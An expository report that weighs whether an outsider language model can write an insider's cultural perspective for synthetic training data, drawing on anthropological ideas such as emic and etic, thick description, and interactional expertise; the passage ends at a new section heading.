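# Can an outsider model write an insider's cultural perspective for training data?

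## What it means to write from inside a culture

A large language model learns to write first from a large body of web pages and books, then from smaller sets of examples that show it how to answer requests. Some of this text is now written by other models, and developers call it synthetic data. They sometimes use it where people have published little. For example, a model trained mostly on English text writes questions, answers and stories about Romanian or Indian life, and another model trains on them.

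An outsider model is a language model whose training text and tuning come mostly from communities other than the one it writes about. It has usually been trained on some text by members of that community too, so being an outsider is a matter of degree. The alternative is native-speaker data, which is text written directly in the language, not translated into it, by people who grew up with the language and live or have lived in the culture. Whether synthetic data can replace native-speaker data depends on what the data is for. A list of wedding dishes is easier to check than an account of what it means to a family when a cousin refuses one of them, and most of the dispute is about text that tries to convey that kind of meaning.

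### Why developers want synthetic data

Models learn mostly from text in English and a handful of other dominant languages, and most of the world's languages have little text by comparison. Even Portuguese has relatively few large text collections, according to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of the language. The study also cites a test of questions about images in 100 languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 88.4 percent on it in English and 50.8 percent in low-resource languages (those with little digital text).

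A capable model can write thousands of examples cheaply. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project for Indian languages, produced about 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, more than any team of human writers could. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of picking out culturally specific topics from a million raw entries at $11 with its own method, $1,750 with a commercial model and over $50,000 with human annotators. Those figures cover only the search for topics, not the cost of having people write the examples.

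Another reason is that cultural content becomes much scarcer in the later stages of training, so a developer who wants it there usually has to add it. Models are first pretrained on web text, then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they held cultural content. It found such content in 65 percent of samples from a multilingual web corpus, 12 percent from a popular fine-tuning set, and under 1 percent from a set for teaching reasoning. The drop is steep, but the comparison is rough because the model read whole documents in the web corpus and only the requests in the other two, and human annotators agreed only loosely about what counts as cultural.

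### From topic list to trained model

The work starts with a list of topics. *BhashaKritika* fixes twelve broad ones, such as Indian culture and society, and splits each into subtopics like lifestyle, philosophy and fashion. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian-first models, instead extracts topics from the addresses of Romanian web pages and keeps about 100,000. Romanians influenced this list indirectly by writing the pages, but nobody asked them which topics matter.

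Zeng and colleagues automate the search further. An encoder turns each Wikipedia entry into a list of numbers, so that entries on similar subjects lie close together whatever their language. The Chinese entry on mathematics lands near the English one, while *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a particular social and moral order in ancient China, lands among other Chinese entries. The method groups the entries and keeps a group as culturally specific if it has at least five members and more than 80 percent of them are in one language. Language professionals with native-level command then scored the results for cultural specificity, the only step that involved people close to the cultures. The choice of topics matters, because fine-tuning raised the model's scores on all four cultural tests when the team used the mined topics but lowered two of them when it used random Wikipedia topics.

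Seed examples come next, giving the model concrete material to imitate or expand. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which builds language tutors, started with a dictionary of 194,000 entries in ten African languages and used models to turn it into 78,900 training items. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating data in 11 languages. Showing the model examples in the target language and having a model revise the drafts worked well, narrowing the gap to real data to as little as 5 percent in some settings. The three tasks measured language processing, not viewpoint. If members of the culture wrote the seeds, their words enter the process at this stage.

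The prompt in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the number of samples to write, the name of the culture and the task, along with a batch of demonstrations and some retrieved source material. Supplying source text so that the model does not write from memory alone is called grounding. Members of the culture may have written the sources, but a developer normally writes the prompt.

Then the model generates the items. For Neurograf v1, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote both the user's request and the reply for each item, so no Romanian wrote either one. Who writes the request matters because a request to explain a festival already assumes a reader who has never been to it. This step excludes members of the culture by design, since anything they wrote would be native-speaker data.

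Filtering removes poor output. When simple rules are not enough, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels text in place of a human rater. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used judges to audit models' answers rather than to filter training data, but the mechanism is the same. Each judge reads a question, an answer and a written rubric, and decides whether the answer has a certain trait, such as wording that places the writer within the community. Two people checked the judge for that trait on 150 answers. One accepted 75 percent of its "insider" labels and the other accepted all of them, whereas both accepted at least 96 percent of its "outsider" labels. When filtering training data, developers can have members of the culture rate the text or use a judge, which may well be an outsider model itself.

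Training on the surviving items comes last. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 pairs of requests and answers. Some projects add preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers where a human or machine judge has picked the one it prefers. The AFRILANGTUTOR team tried fine-tuning and preference tuning separately and together. A member of the culture who judges these pairs has some say over what the model learns to write. *UPDESH* (2025), which covers 13 Indian languages, advises developers to engage native speakers in choosing seeds and in evaluation. Native speakers then work at the start and end of the process, and the model writes everything in between.

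### Emic and etic

Anthropologists have argued about inside and outside descriptions for far longer, and have more exact words for them. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces the terms to Kenneth Pike, an American linguist who studied unwritten languages and coined them in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics records the sounds of all languages in one notation, while phonemics works out which differences of sound matter to speakers of a given language. English speakers treat *r* and *l* as different sounds, so "rip" and "lip" are two words. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in "great" quite differently, but both hear the same word.

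Pike extended this to behaviour in general. An etic description sorts what people do into categories that a researcher fixed in advance to compare cultures. An emic description uses the differences that members of the culture treat as significant, consciously or not. In one of his examples, an observer sees a family eating together in the morning, but to the family this is breakfast.

Pike treated etic description mainly as a starting point, which an emic account would gradually replace. Marvin Harris, an American anthropologist who explained customs by material conditions, rejected this priority. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (1976), he argued that etic analysis should lead to etic findings, which may contradict what members believe about themselves. His best-known case came from southern India, where farmers said they fed all calves alike, but statistics showed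 that male calves were much more likely to die. The farmers said this was because males are weaker. Harris concluded that farmers were culling the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats, because religion forbade slaughter and nobody there needed male draught animals.

Harris did not think that an observer could guess the emic side, either. In a small Brazilian town he saw children walking to school in one shoe. The children and their parents told him that siblings were sharing a pair to save money, though an observer could reasonably have guessed that the children liked going barefoot. For Harris, learning the emic side requires this kind of questioning. This is a difficulty for a language model, which writes from memory without questioning anyone, though its training text may contain answers that people gave to someone else.

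Neither man based the distinction on who gives the description. Harris pointed out that informants give etic descriptions whenever they answer in the observer's categories, for instance when they count who was present. Mostowlansky and Rota quote the religion scholar Steven Sutcliffe, who says the terms concern "how, rather than by whom" an object of knowledge is constructed.

### Thick description

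A description is thick to the extent that it includes the meaning of an act. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) dates the idea to work by the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle in 1968. Ryle imagined two boys whose right eyelids snap shut. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A third boy might make the movement to mock the wink, after practising at home in front of a mirror. "He contracted his eyelid" is a thin description of all three. A thick description of the boy at the mirror has to mention the friend, the wink, the convention that makes it a signal, and the joke he is planning.

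In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) brought the idea into anthropology and defined the ethnographer's work by it. He illustrated it with a story from his field notes, set in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Men from a rebel tribe robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Cohen then rode out with a small armed company and a sheikh who was party to his trade pact, and they seized the tribe's sheep. Thinly described, this was a raid. The tribesmen rode out to fight, but when they saw who had the flock, they recognised a claim for compensation, and after long talks they settled it at 500 sheep. The French officers who saw Cohen return with the animals could not make sense of his story, so they took him for a spy and imprisoned him.

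Papers on AI often merge this with the previous distinction. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024), a survey of more than 90 papers, describes an outsider's understanding of culture as thin and credits thick description with capturing the insider's view. Other papers use the terms differently. *CURE* (2025) uses "thin" for questions detached from any context, such as those in the World Values Survey, and "thick" for tests that make a model justify its answer from the details of a situation. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses "thin" for abstract categories that someone imposes without understanding what they mean to the people involved.

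Both insiders and outsiders can write thick or thin descriptions of a culture. "Thick" came to mean "insider" because a thick description has to report what an act means to those who take part. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) names as a canonical thick description Bronisław Malinowski's study of the Kula ring, an exchange of shell ornaments among islands off New Guinea. Malinowski was a foreigner whose years of fieldwork enabled him to write it. An islander who ticks "very important" beside "tradition" on a questionnaire is an insider giving a thin description. Emic wording can also be thin. "We had breakfast" uses the family's own category but tells a stranger almost nothing. Knowing whether an outsider model or a native speaker wrote a text is therefore not enough to tell whether it is thick.

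### Knowledge, stance and meaning

A claim that a model "captures a cultural perspective" can mean at least three things. It can mean cultural knowledge, such as checkable facts about what people eat at a feast. It can mean an insider stance, which is wording that places the writer within the group, for example by assuming shared knowledge instead of explaining it. Or it can mean insider meaning, which is what a practice means to members, including what they dispute about it and what they leave unsaid. This division is the report's own, and later sections sort the evidence by it. Sahu and colleagues instead sort cultural data into knowledge, preferences, social dynamics and bias, which separates texts more by subject than by the position they are written from.

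The training item below is an invention, as are the valley and its customs. The request is for a few sentences about the harvest supper. A version that offers only knowledge might run:

> At the harvest supper, neighbours eat a stew of mutton and barley from a common pot. The oldest person present begins. Guests leave a little food in the bowl when they finish.

Here is the same content with an insider stance:

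> You know our harvest supper. We have mutton and barley, everyone sits round the one pot, and nobody lifts a spoon before Grandmother. And of course we never scrape the bowl.

And here is an attempt at insider meaning:

> My uncle scraped his bowl clean the year he and my father divided the land. Nobody spoke. My mother filled it again and stood there until he ate. My aunt still calls that kindness, and my father laughs when she says it.

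In this imaginary valley, emptying your bowl implies that the host is stingy, so the uncle was making a remark about the land. The mother's refill was either a peace offering or a rebuke, and the family has never agreed which. The text omits these explanations because a neighbour would not need them.

The second version adds almost nothing to the first except pronouns and a tone of familiarity, which a model can produce on request. The meaning in the third version doesn't depend on "my" and "our" either. An ethnographer could convey the same insider meaning in an outsider's voice by writing that guests in the valley scrape their bowls to shame a host, and that families argue for years over how the host responded. More troubling, the custom is made up, and nothing in the wording reveals that. An outsider model could write an equally assured scene about a real valley, and only someone who knew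 the place could tell whether a clean bowl means anything there.

Knowledge, stance and insider meaning also need different tests. Knowledge can be checked against an answer key. For stance, Pawar and colleagues build on the insider and outsider labels of *InsideOut* (2025), instructing their judge to look at how an answer positions its writer and ignore whether the facts are right. Insider meaning has no comparable key. Members of a culture can say whether a text seems authentic to them, but they may disagree, and their disagreement may be part of the meaning.

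Published claims tend not to distinguish the three. Zeng and colleagues asked a model to explain the differences between Chinese and American New Year celebrations, before and after fine-tuning on their synthetic data. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned "vibrant parades". Afterwards, it mentioned cleaning the house to sweep away bad luck and the Spring Festival Gala on television. They present this as a move from surface-level summary to a genuine understanding of culture, but by the division used here it is a gain in knowledge. The new text still describes the festival for someone who has never celebrated it, which is reasonable given the request, and includes little about what the evening means to a family watching the gala. Sahu and colleagues found a similar emphasis on knowledge in training data, with facts and general cultural references making up the largest part of the cultural material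 in every dataset they labelled.

People who disagree about outsider models mostly disagree about insider meaning, and their views fall into three groups. The first is that only people who take part in a practice can write what it means from the inside. The second is that an outsider can learn to write it, much as Geertz thought that a person need not be a native to understand one. The third is that insiders should supply or choose the material, regardless of who or what does the writing.

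## The view that only participants can write insider meanings

On this view, reading about a practice is enough to describe it but not enough to write what it means from the inside. The argument about language models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn some of what a practice means only by taking part in it and living with the consequences.
2. They never write much of this down.
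3. A language model has only text to learn from, and for many communities outsiders wrote most of it.
4. A model can therefore describe such a practice, but it cannot testify about it.

The conclusion claims both that the model lacks the knowledge, because nobody put it into the training text, and that the model wasn't there. A witness's account is evidence because the witness saw the event, and someone who correctly guesses what happened is still not a witness. If a model writes that an uncle scraped his bowl clean at a harvest supper, it isn't describing a real uncle it saw, even if many real uncles have done this. Better training text might supply the missing knowledge, but it couldn't make the model a witness.

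### What people learn by taking part

Anthropologists have long treated taking part as the way to learn insider meanings. Malinowski, in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), wrote that an ethnographer should aim "to grasp the native's point of view, his relation to life". In the book's preface, James Frazer described how Malinowski lived for months among the Trobriand Islanders, watched them at work and at play, and talked with them in their own language without an interpreter. Malinowski was a foreigner, so his example supports a claim about participation, not ancestry. That makes the view easier to accept for people, since outsiders can learn by taking part, but it still rules out models, which can't live among the people they describe.

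It is harder to say how much participation is enough. *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (Narayan, 1993) quotes Paul Stoller, an anthropologist who kept returning to the Songhay people of Niger. His teacher there told him that he was learning about the Songhay for now, but would have to grow old with them to understand them. Someone who grows old in a village has to live with its marriages, debts and grudges, which a visiting ethnographer can leave behind. Stoller also wrote that the Songhay close their worlds of sorcery and possession to outsiders, including Songhay who don't belong to those worlds.

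Some of what participants know is hard for them to put into words. As a child visiting Nasik, a town in western India, Narayan knew not to touch the Brahman cook as he bent to serve the food. She could not have explained this in terms of "purity and pollution", a phrase she learned only when she studied anthropology.

Other things are easy to put into words, but people say them only if someone asks in the right way. Robert Levy, a psychiatrist who did fieldwork in Tahiti and Nepal, developed an approach called person-centered ethnography around this. He and Douglas Hollan contrast two ways of asking a Tahitian man about supercision, a genital cutting that serves as a rite of passage. An interviewer can ask him to describe exactly how and why Tahitians do it, or ask whether his own supercision changed his life, what he felt at the time and what he thinks of it now. A model can describe the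 rite as well as its sources allow, but it hasn't undergone it, so it can only compose what some man might have said about his own. Levy and Hollan add that the personal questions usually require a much longer acquaintance. That is one reason to expect fewer of the answers in print.

Still, Narayan's memory of the cook is now in print, and a model may well have trained on it. How much stays unwritten must vary widely between communities, depending on how many members have published memoirs or novels, or argued online.

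### Researchers who interviewed a model

Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the argument in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*. They asked 19 researchers in the United States who had experience with interview studies to repeat an interview from their own work, with GPT-4-turbo in the participant's place. Each researcher brought a real transcript for comparison, wrote a description of the person the model should play, and questioned the model for 30 to 45 minutes. The topics included gig work, care of older people and immigrants' use of social media, so "insider" here mostly means a member of an occupation or social group rather than a national culture.

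Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand, but the model did better than they expected. One who had interviewed older adults recognised in the model's answers their complaint that care home residents have little say over routines and activities. Another found that the answers matched her results well, and began to question her own method, because she had often recruited people through social media and so might also have missed those who are rarely online. These matches show that some insider knowledge does get into text, contrary to the premise that it stays out.

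The differences appeared after several more questions. Real ride-hailing drivers had digressed into stories, such as one about a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, while the model kept to the point. Occupational therapists working with Alzheimer's patients had at first given the approved answer, that they try not to separate people with dementia from everyone else. On the fourth day they said they often have to. The researcher thought a model would stop at the approved answer. The model's answers averaged about 350 words, and one researcher complained of "detail without depth".

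A model playing a gig worker might also answer questions that he would avoid. One worker had been reluctant to discuss a sensitive topic, though the interviewer could tell that he knew more. Insider meaning includes what members leave unsaid, so a full answer can be wrong even if its facts are right. The model tended to accept the premise of a question as well. When a researcher assumed that apps tell drivers little about their work, some of the real drivers replied that they got all the information they needed.

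The study has weaknesses as a test of what models can do. The researchers knew they were talking to a model, and several feared that such tools would discredit their field. They used one model from 2024 with no fine-tuning, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Developers may be able to fix the vagueness and excessive agreement.

Some of the researchers got concrete anecdotes from the model with careful prompting, but questioned whether the anecdotes were valid as data. A better model would write more convincing stories, but it wouldn't resolve this doubt, because a story about a broken-down car is evidence about a driver's life only if a car broke down.

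In 2026, Schmer-Galunder, an anthropological critic of AI, made a related point with the term "cargo cult". After the Second World War, as the story goes, islanders in Melanesia built bamboo control towers and carved wooden headphones to bring back the American planes that had delivered goods. Schmer-Galunder compares this to a chatbot that writes "I love you", which has the right form but no one behind it who loves. The comparison works for testimony but is less convincing for training data, where a text can be useful with nobody behind it. The bamboo towers failed because no planes landed, whereas if a model's story about a family quarrel gets the quarrel right, a reader can still learn from it how such quarrels go, and perhaps another model can too.

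### Who counts as an insider

The argument so far treats participants as one group with one view. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, the American sociologist Merton (1972) examined the assumption behind this, which he called the doctrine of the Insider. It holds that members of a group have unique or privileged access to certain kinds of knowledge, and that outsiders cannot gain this knowledge because of their place in society. His main case was the call for a "black social science", and he thought similar claims about sex, age, religion or nationality worked the same way. He also described an opposite doctrine, that outsiders see better because they are detached.

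Merton replied to both that everyone holds many social positions at once, which he called a status set. A Romanian nurse who grew up Baptist in an Orthodox village is an insider among Romanians, nurses and Baptists, but an outsider to her neighbours' Orthodox Easter. A doctrine that grants or denies access based on one membership can't account for her case. Merton ended by describing how insiders and outsiders build social knowledge through exchange.

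This reply is a good defence of human outsiders but a much weaker one of models. Every human outsider is an insider somewhere. An ethnographer who has never been to a harvest supper has probably sat through a tense family meal at home, and can use that experience as a starting point. A model belongs to no group and has only text about either kind of meal.

Narayan tests the idea of the insider on anthropologists. She grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother, and colleagues treated her as a "native" anthropologist when she studied India. Villagers in the Himalayan foothills sometimes introduced her as a local and sometimes as a woman from Bombay. At weddings, where a foreign guest added prestige, they introduced her as an American.

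Her other main example is M. N. Srinivas, one of India's most respected anthropologists. He was a Brahman who had grown up in a city and studied at Oxford. In the 1940s he planned fieldwork in Rampura, a village in his home region of Mysore, partly to understand his own roots. The headman reprimanded him for shaving after a ritual bath instead of before it. The villagers liked him, but they collectively kept him from learning the details of unpleasant incidents involving sex, money and vendettas. A developer looking for a native writer to produce text about Rampura would probably have been glad to hire Srinivas, but the data would have lacked those details.

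Narayan concludes that people know a society "from particular locations within it", and that class, education and emigration can matter as much as birth. She also quotes Jacques Maquet, who argued in 1964 that knowledge from one position is partial but not false, and that the error is to treat it as the whole. These arguments rule out the simple version of the view, that any native speaker can supply the insider meaning.

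If insider knowledge always comes from a particular position, such as a headman's or a barber's, then a model's text that blends many positions is not an insider's view. Kapania and colleagues' interviewees noticed this blending. A researcher who studied software that manages workers found that the model's "worker" praised benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. Another saw arguments from several of her real participants merged into one answer.

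A developer can tell the model which position to write from, but the model may still describe that position from outside. One researcher asked GPT-4 to play an 18-year-old, low-income Latina from Southeast Texas with a place at an elite university, and then to play an applicant to such a university with no other details. The second character had started preparing early, with ample resources and strong family support. The researcher thought the Latina student's answers focused on what her community lacked. In other interviews, the model explained its character's views by identity, opening one answer with "Being non-binary and Black". The researchers pointed out that people don't always talk about themselves like this.

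Common ways of making synthetic data hide these positions further. Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, studied 52 papers from five leading conferences, the oldest from 2008. Their method, critical discourse analysis, looks at how a field's habits of writing make some things easy to say and push others out of view. They found three recurring practices:

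- **Treating diversity as a variation on a general technical problem.** About half of the papers used the word "diverse" or "diversity", but only one started from the needs of particular users. These were online shoppers in countries such as India who misspell English search terms.
- **Reusing whatever data and models already exist.** Existing datasets went into 47 of the papers, and 46 used language models to generate text. One team based synthetic Spanish therapy transcripts on 30 hours of YouTube videos, and so lost the gestures and other non-verbal signals that therapists rely on.
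- **Asking people to judge the results without saying who they are.** Of the 32 papers with human evaluation, 17 gave no basic details about the evaluators.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues call the result "cultural scarcity", a term they take from Jérôme Tharaud for the systematic removal or absence of cultural diversity, context and alternative perspectives, which leaves data with an apparent "view from nowhere". Their counts depend on what researchers reported as well as what they did, so a paper that omits its evaluators' backgrounds may still have had excellent evaluators. The most common generators in the 52 papers were also BART and GPT-2, which are tiny by 2026 standards. The analysis is therefore good evidence of careless practice, but not much evidence about what an outsider model can't do when used carefully.

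These replies weaken the premise about taking part. Participation still teaches things that are hard to learn from reading, but what it teaches depends on a person's position in the community. It is also still plausible that much goes unwritten, though more so for Songhay sorcery than for American students. The premise about the model's training text is the easiest to change, since a developer can add text by members. The claim that the model cannot know should therefore be weakened to the claim that it often doesn't know, especially where members have published little, which experiments can check. The replies don't weaken the claim that the model cannot testify.

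### Knowing and having standing

Even if a model got everything right, members of the community might still object that it lacks the authority to speak for them. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her opening examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native women in the first person, as if she were one of them. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over". Alcoff reports that they objected because the books disempowered Native authors, a concern that would apply even if the books contained no mistakes.

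A dataset of first-person stories about "our" suppers and "our" funerals raises the same complaint on a larger scale. It may take a place that members' own writing could have filled, along with any pay and credit for that writing. Changing "we" to "they" would not resolve the complaint for Alcoff, who argues that speaking about people is as problematic as speaking for them, because in both cases the writer tells others who those people are.

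Alcoff does not conclude that outsiders should keep quiet. MIT's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), course notes on her essay, lists her reasons. Silence can fail people who can't speak for themselves, and some speakers choose it mainly to avoid criticism. She asks people who speak for others to examine why they want to, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its likely effects. A model can't be accountable to a village in any useful sense, but a developer can, though villagers would first have to find out that the dataset exists and who checked it.

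Hiring a member of the group doesn't automatically solve the problem of standing. The philosopher Leo Townsend (2021) distinguishes two things that listeners may attribute to such a person: knowledge about the group, and a privileged position from which to express its perspective. After thirty years of fieldwork, an ethnographer may know more about the harvest supper than a teenager who lives there, but the teenager still has a better claim to say "we". Townsend worries that members of subordinated groups can find it hard to escape the role of representative, even when they say that they speak only for themselves. *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology* recounts a more modest hope that some anthropologists had for native colleagues, that they might speak "from" their people instead of "for" them. A native speaker who writes training data could reasonably ask to be treated the same way.

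The members who are asked to speak for a group may not represent the rest of it. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz, 2020) describes how Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher of Nigerian descent, feels uneasy when people in elite settings want him to speak for poorer Black people. According to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), he thinks that deferring to whichever members are present gives too much power to a group's elite. Native-speaker data could easily have the same problem, because companies that recruit writers online are likely to reach educated and well-connected people first.

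Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have more of what she calls interpretive sovereignty, the authority to say what their own practices and values mean. She thinks machine-learning researchers now hold much of this authority because of their technical skill, which doesn't qualify them to interpret other people's cultures. She acknowledges that anthropologists also have a poor record, having developed many of their best-known concepts in the service of colonial administrations. Her proposal concerns who should decide, so it would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

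Birhane's *Cheap science, real harm* (2025) discusses a United Nations University proposal for language-model agents that would "authentically represent" refugees living in Chad and eastern Sudan. The stated aims were to collect data quickly in dangerous or urgent situations, and to avoid language barriers and interpreter bias. Birhane objects that the agents would be inaccurate. She cites an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets that found little or no representation of Africa, and argues that a model trained on such data reproduces a statistical average of mostly Western material. She also objects that simulation conflicts with the values of including and understanding people, and she repeats other critics' charge of "diversity washing", meaning that synthetic data lets an organisation look inclusive without including anyone.

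If the agents predicted refugees' survey answers well, the complaint about accuracy would be much weaker. But the refugees would still have had no chance to refuse a question, dispute its wording or ask for something in return. One of the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study, who works on activism, did not want to talk to a computer and be told that trans lives matter: "I wanna talk, I wanna be heard."

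The proposal cites a real danger, and Alcoff's point about people who are in no position to speak for themselves counts in the proposal's favour. A simulated interview could help an aid team draft its questions before it reaches a camp. Some of the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study would similarly accept using a model to try out an interview plan. The problem arises when an agency records the model's answers as what refugees said.

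## The view that an outsider can learn to write them

People who think an outsider model can write insider meanings can accept that the model is not a witness, and dispute only the claim that it can't know enough to write them.

Their main premise is that meaning is public. As Geertz wrote in 1973, "Culture is public because meaning is." A wink is a signal only because the people around the winker share a convention about it, so the convention can't be a secret in one person's head. Geertz compared culture to a Beethoven quartet, which is the music that anyone in the room can hear, rather than the score, the players' skill or a listener's understanding of it.

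If this is right, a child in the village learns what a scraped bowl means much as a stranger would have to, because neither can look into other people's minds. The child watches what people do, hears what they say about it, and makes mistakes that someone corrects. Geertz thought that foreigners fail to understand Moroccans mainly because they are unfamiliar with the world in which Moroccans' acts count as signs, and people can become familiar with a world they weren't born into.

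A language model is at a disadvantage because it learns from text without observing how members of a culture behave. Its advantage is that it has read far more than any ethnographer could, including memoirs and arguments by members as well as monographs about them. The view holds for models only if words alone can convey enough of the meaning and the training text contains enough of the right words.

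### Understanding without becoming a native

A year later, in *From the Native's Point of View*, Geertz (1974) asked how an outsider's understanding is possible at all. Malinowski's private field diary, published after his death, prompted the question. Malinowski was famous for grasping the native's point of view, but the diary showed that he had been rude about the islanders and had spent much of his time wishing he were somewhere else. Geertz reasoned that if Malinowski understood them anyway, it can't have been through an unusual gift for feeling what they felt.

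Geertz borrowed the terms "experience-near" and "experience-distant" from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. People naturally use experience-near concepts, such as "love", to say what they or others see, feel or think. Specialists use experience-distant concepts, such as the psychoanalytic term "object cathexis", for scientific or practical purposes. The difference is one of degree, with "fear" nearer to experience than "phobia". Geertz offered this as a simpler way to describe the contrast between emic and etic, and he wanted ethnographers to use both kinds of concept. Otherwise, he wrote, an account of witchcraft will read as if either a witch or a geometer had written it.

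Geertz himself studied the names, words and institutions through which people represent themselves to one another, rather than imagining himself as a rice farmer and seeing what he thought. In the Moroccan town of Sefrou, people identify a man by his *nisba*, a word formed from his place, tribe, trade or sect. One man Geertz knew was a Sefroui to his workmates in the city of Fez, a Yazghi to people in Sefrou outside his tribe, and an Ydiri to most of his fellow tribesmen. Geertz concluded that speakers use a *nisba* to place a man relative to themselves but learn very little from it about what he is like.

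In Bali, Geertz studied *lek*, which translators usually render as "shame". Balinese names and titles identify a person by their part in a permanent drama. A fifth child, for example, receives the same birth-order name as the first. Geertz therefore argued that *lek* is closer to stage fright, the fear that the individual will show through the part. He reached such readings by going back and forth between a detail and the whole way of life until each made sense of the other, as someone learning baseball must do with the catcher's mitt and the game.

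Geertz did not need to feel *lek* himself to do this. He wrote that understanding people's inner lives is more like "grasping a proverb, catching an allusion, seeing a joke" than like communion. That is encouraging for language models, because proverbs, allusions and most jokes are made of words.

But Geertz supports only part of what developers want. He wrote in 1973 that he was trying neither to become a native nor to mimic one, and that only "romantics or spies" would see any point in it. He wrote about *lek* in an analyst's voice. By his definition, only a native gives a first-order interpretation of a culture, and the anthropologist interprets that interpretation. A developer who asks a model for first-person stories about "our" suppers is asking for the mimicry that Geertz rejected. He also warned against trusting an interpretation because it is coherent, since nothing is as coherent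 as a paranoid's delusion or "a swindler's story". Language models can write a coherent account of almost anything, so the warning applies to them even more than to ethnographers.

### What members leave out

Outsiders may even have an advantage over members in noticing what members take for granted. Geertz pointed out that people use experience-near concepts without realising that any concepts are involved, an attitude he summed up as "What else could you call a hippopotamus?" A visitor who has to ask about something is more likely to write down the answer.

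This could affect what a model learns from each language. In *GeoMLAMA* (2022), Yin and colleagues used 3,125 prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili to test 11 multilingual models on everyday facts that differ between the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, such as the colour of a bride's dress. A country's own language was not always the best for drawing out facts about it, and some languages worked better for a foreign country than for their own. One explanation is that Chinese writers have little reason to tell Chinese readers that brides wear red, while people writing about China for foreigners have a reason to mention it. Another is that these models, which were small by current standards, handled some languages better than others.

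Evidence about attitudes is mixed. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues had models answer survey questions in the role of particular Egyptians. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, came about 3 percentage points closer to the Egyptians' real answers when the questions were in Arabic instead of English. Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model trained mostly on English, did about 3 points worse in Arabic.

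A writer needs to know what is obvious to members and also when to leave it unsaid. The invented story about the uncle who scraped his bowl depends on a rule that the narrator never states. To write it, a model would have to learn the rule somewhere, perhaps from a visitor's account, and then leave it out. This is a good argument for training on both outsiders' books, which spell out the rules, and members' stories, which show how people write when everyone already knows them.

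### Talking like a member

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have made the most careful case that an outsider can learn to talk like an insider through words alone. From the mid-1990s Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He could not do their experiments or their mathematics, but by the end of the decade he was talking physics with them much as they did with each other. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of a heated argument he had in 2000 with the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins argued that the team had not learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build the big machines with confidence.

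They call this ability interactional expertise, meaning mastery of a group's talk without mastery of its practice. They accept that a group needs both language and practice to develop its understanding of the world, but argue that an individual immersed in the group's language can acquire that understanding from the language alone. Collins illustrated this with a lion cub that could learn to talk and grows up among people. Its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on chairs, but it would learn to talk about chairs as people do, because the people around it sit on them.

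Collins and Evans's boldest claim is the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise could do as well as a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Their first evidence was the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent. They admit that Sacks was writing for another purpose and isn't a reliable source for theirs. They also think the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

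Collins has argued that computers can't be intelligent because nobody can socialise them, although the hypothesis seems to suit language models. Their lack of bodies isn't his reason, since he thinks Madeleine shows how little body a speaker needs. In his account, people learn a language by taking part in conversation, and much of what they learn is tacit, so reading a great deal of text might not count as socialisation. He and Evans also suspect that a person's command of a group's language fades without regular contact with its practitioners. A model has the same problem after its training cutoff, unless someone keeps supplying it with newer text.

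Collins reached his view of computers in the 1990s, and models trained on text have since gone further than he might have expected. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, examined a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused, but it apologised and gave a reason, as polite English speakers do to soften a refusal. Roose, by contrast, repeatedly ignored its questions about himself. The anthropologist Dell Hymes used the term "communicative competence" for the ability to speak in ways that suit the culture and the situation. Jones and colleagues argue that a model can have a surprising amount of this competence without having intentions or any other inner state. Their example is a single chat in American English, though, and few other ways of talking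 are so well represented in training text.

### The Imitation Game

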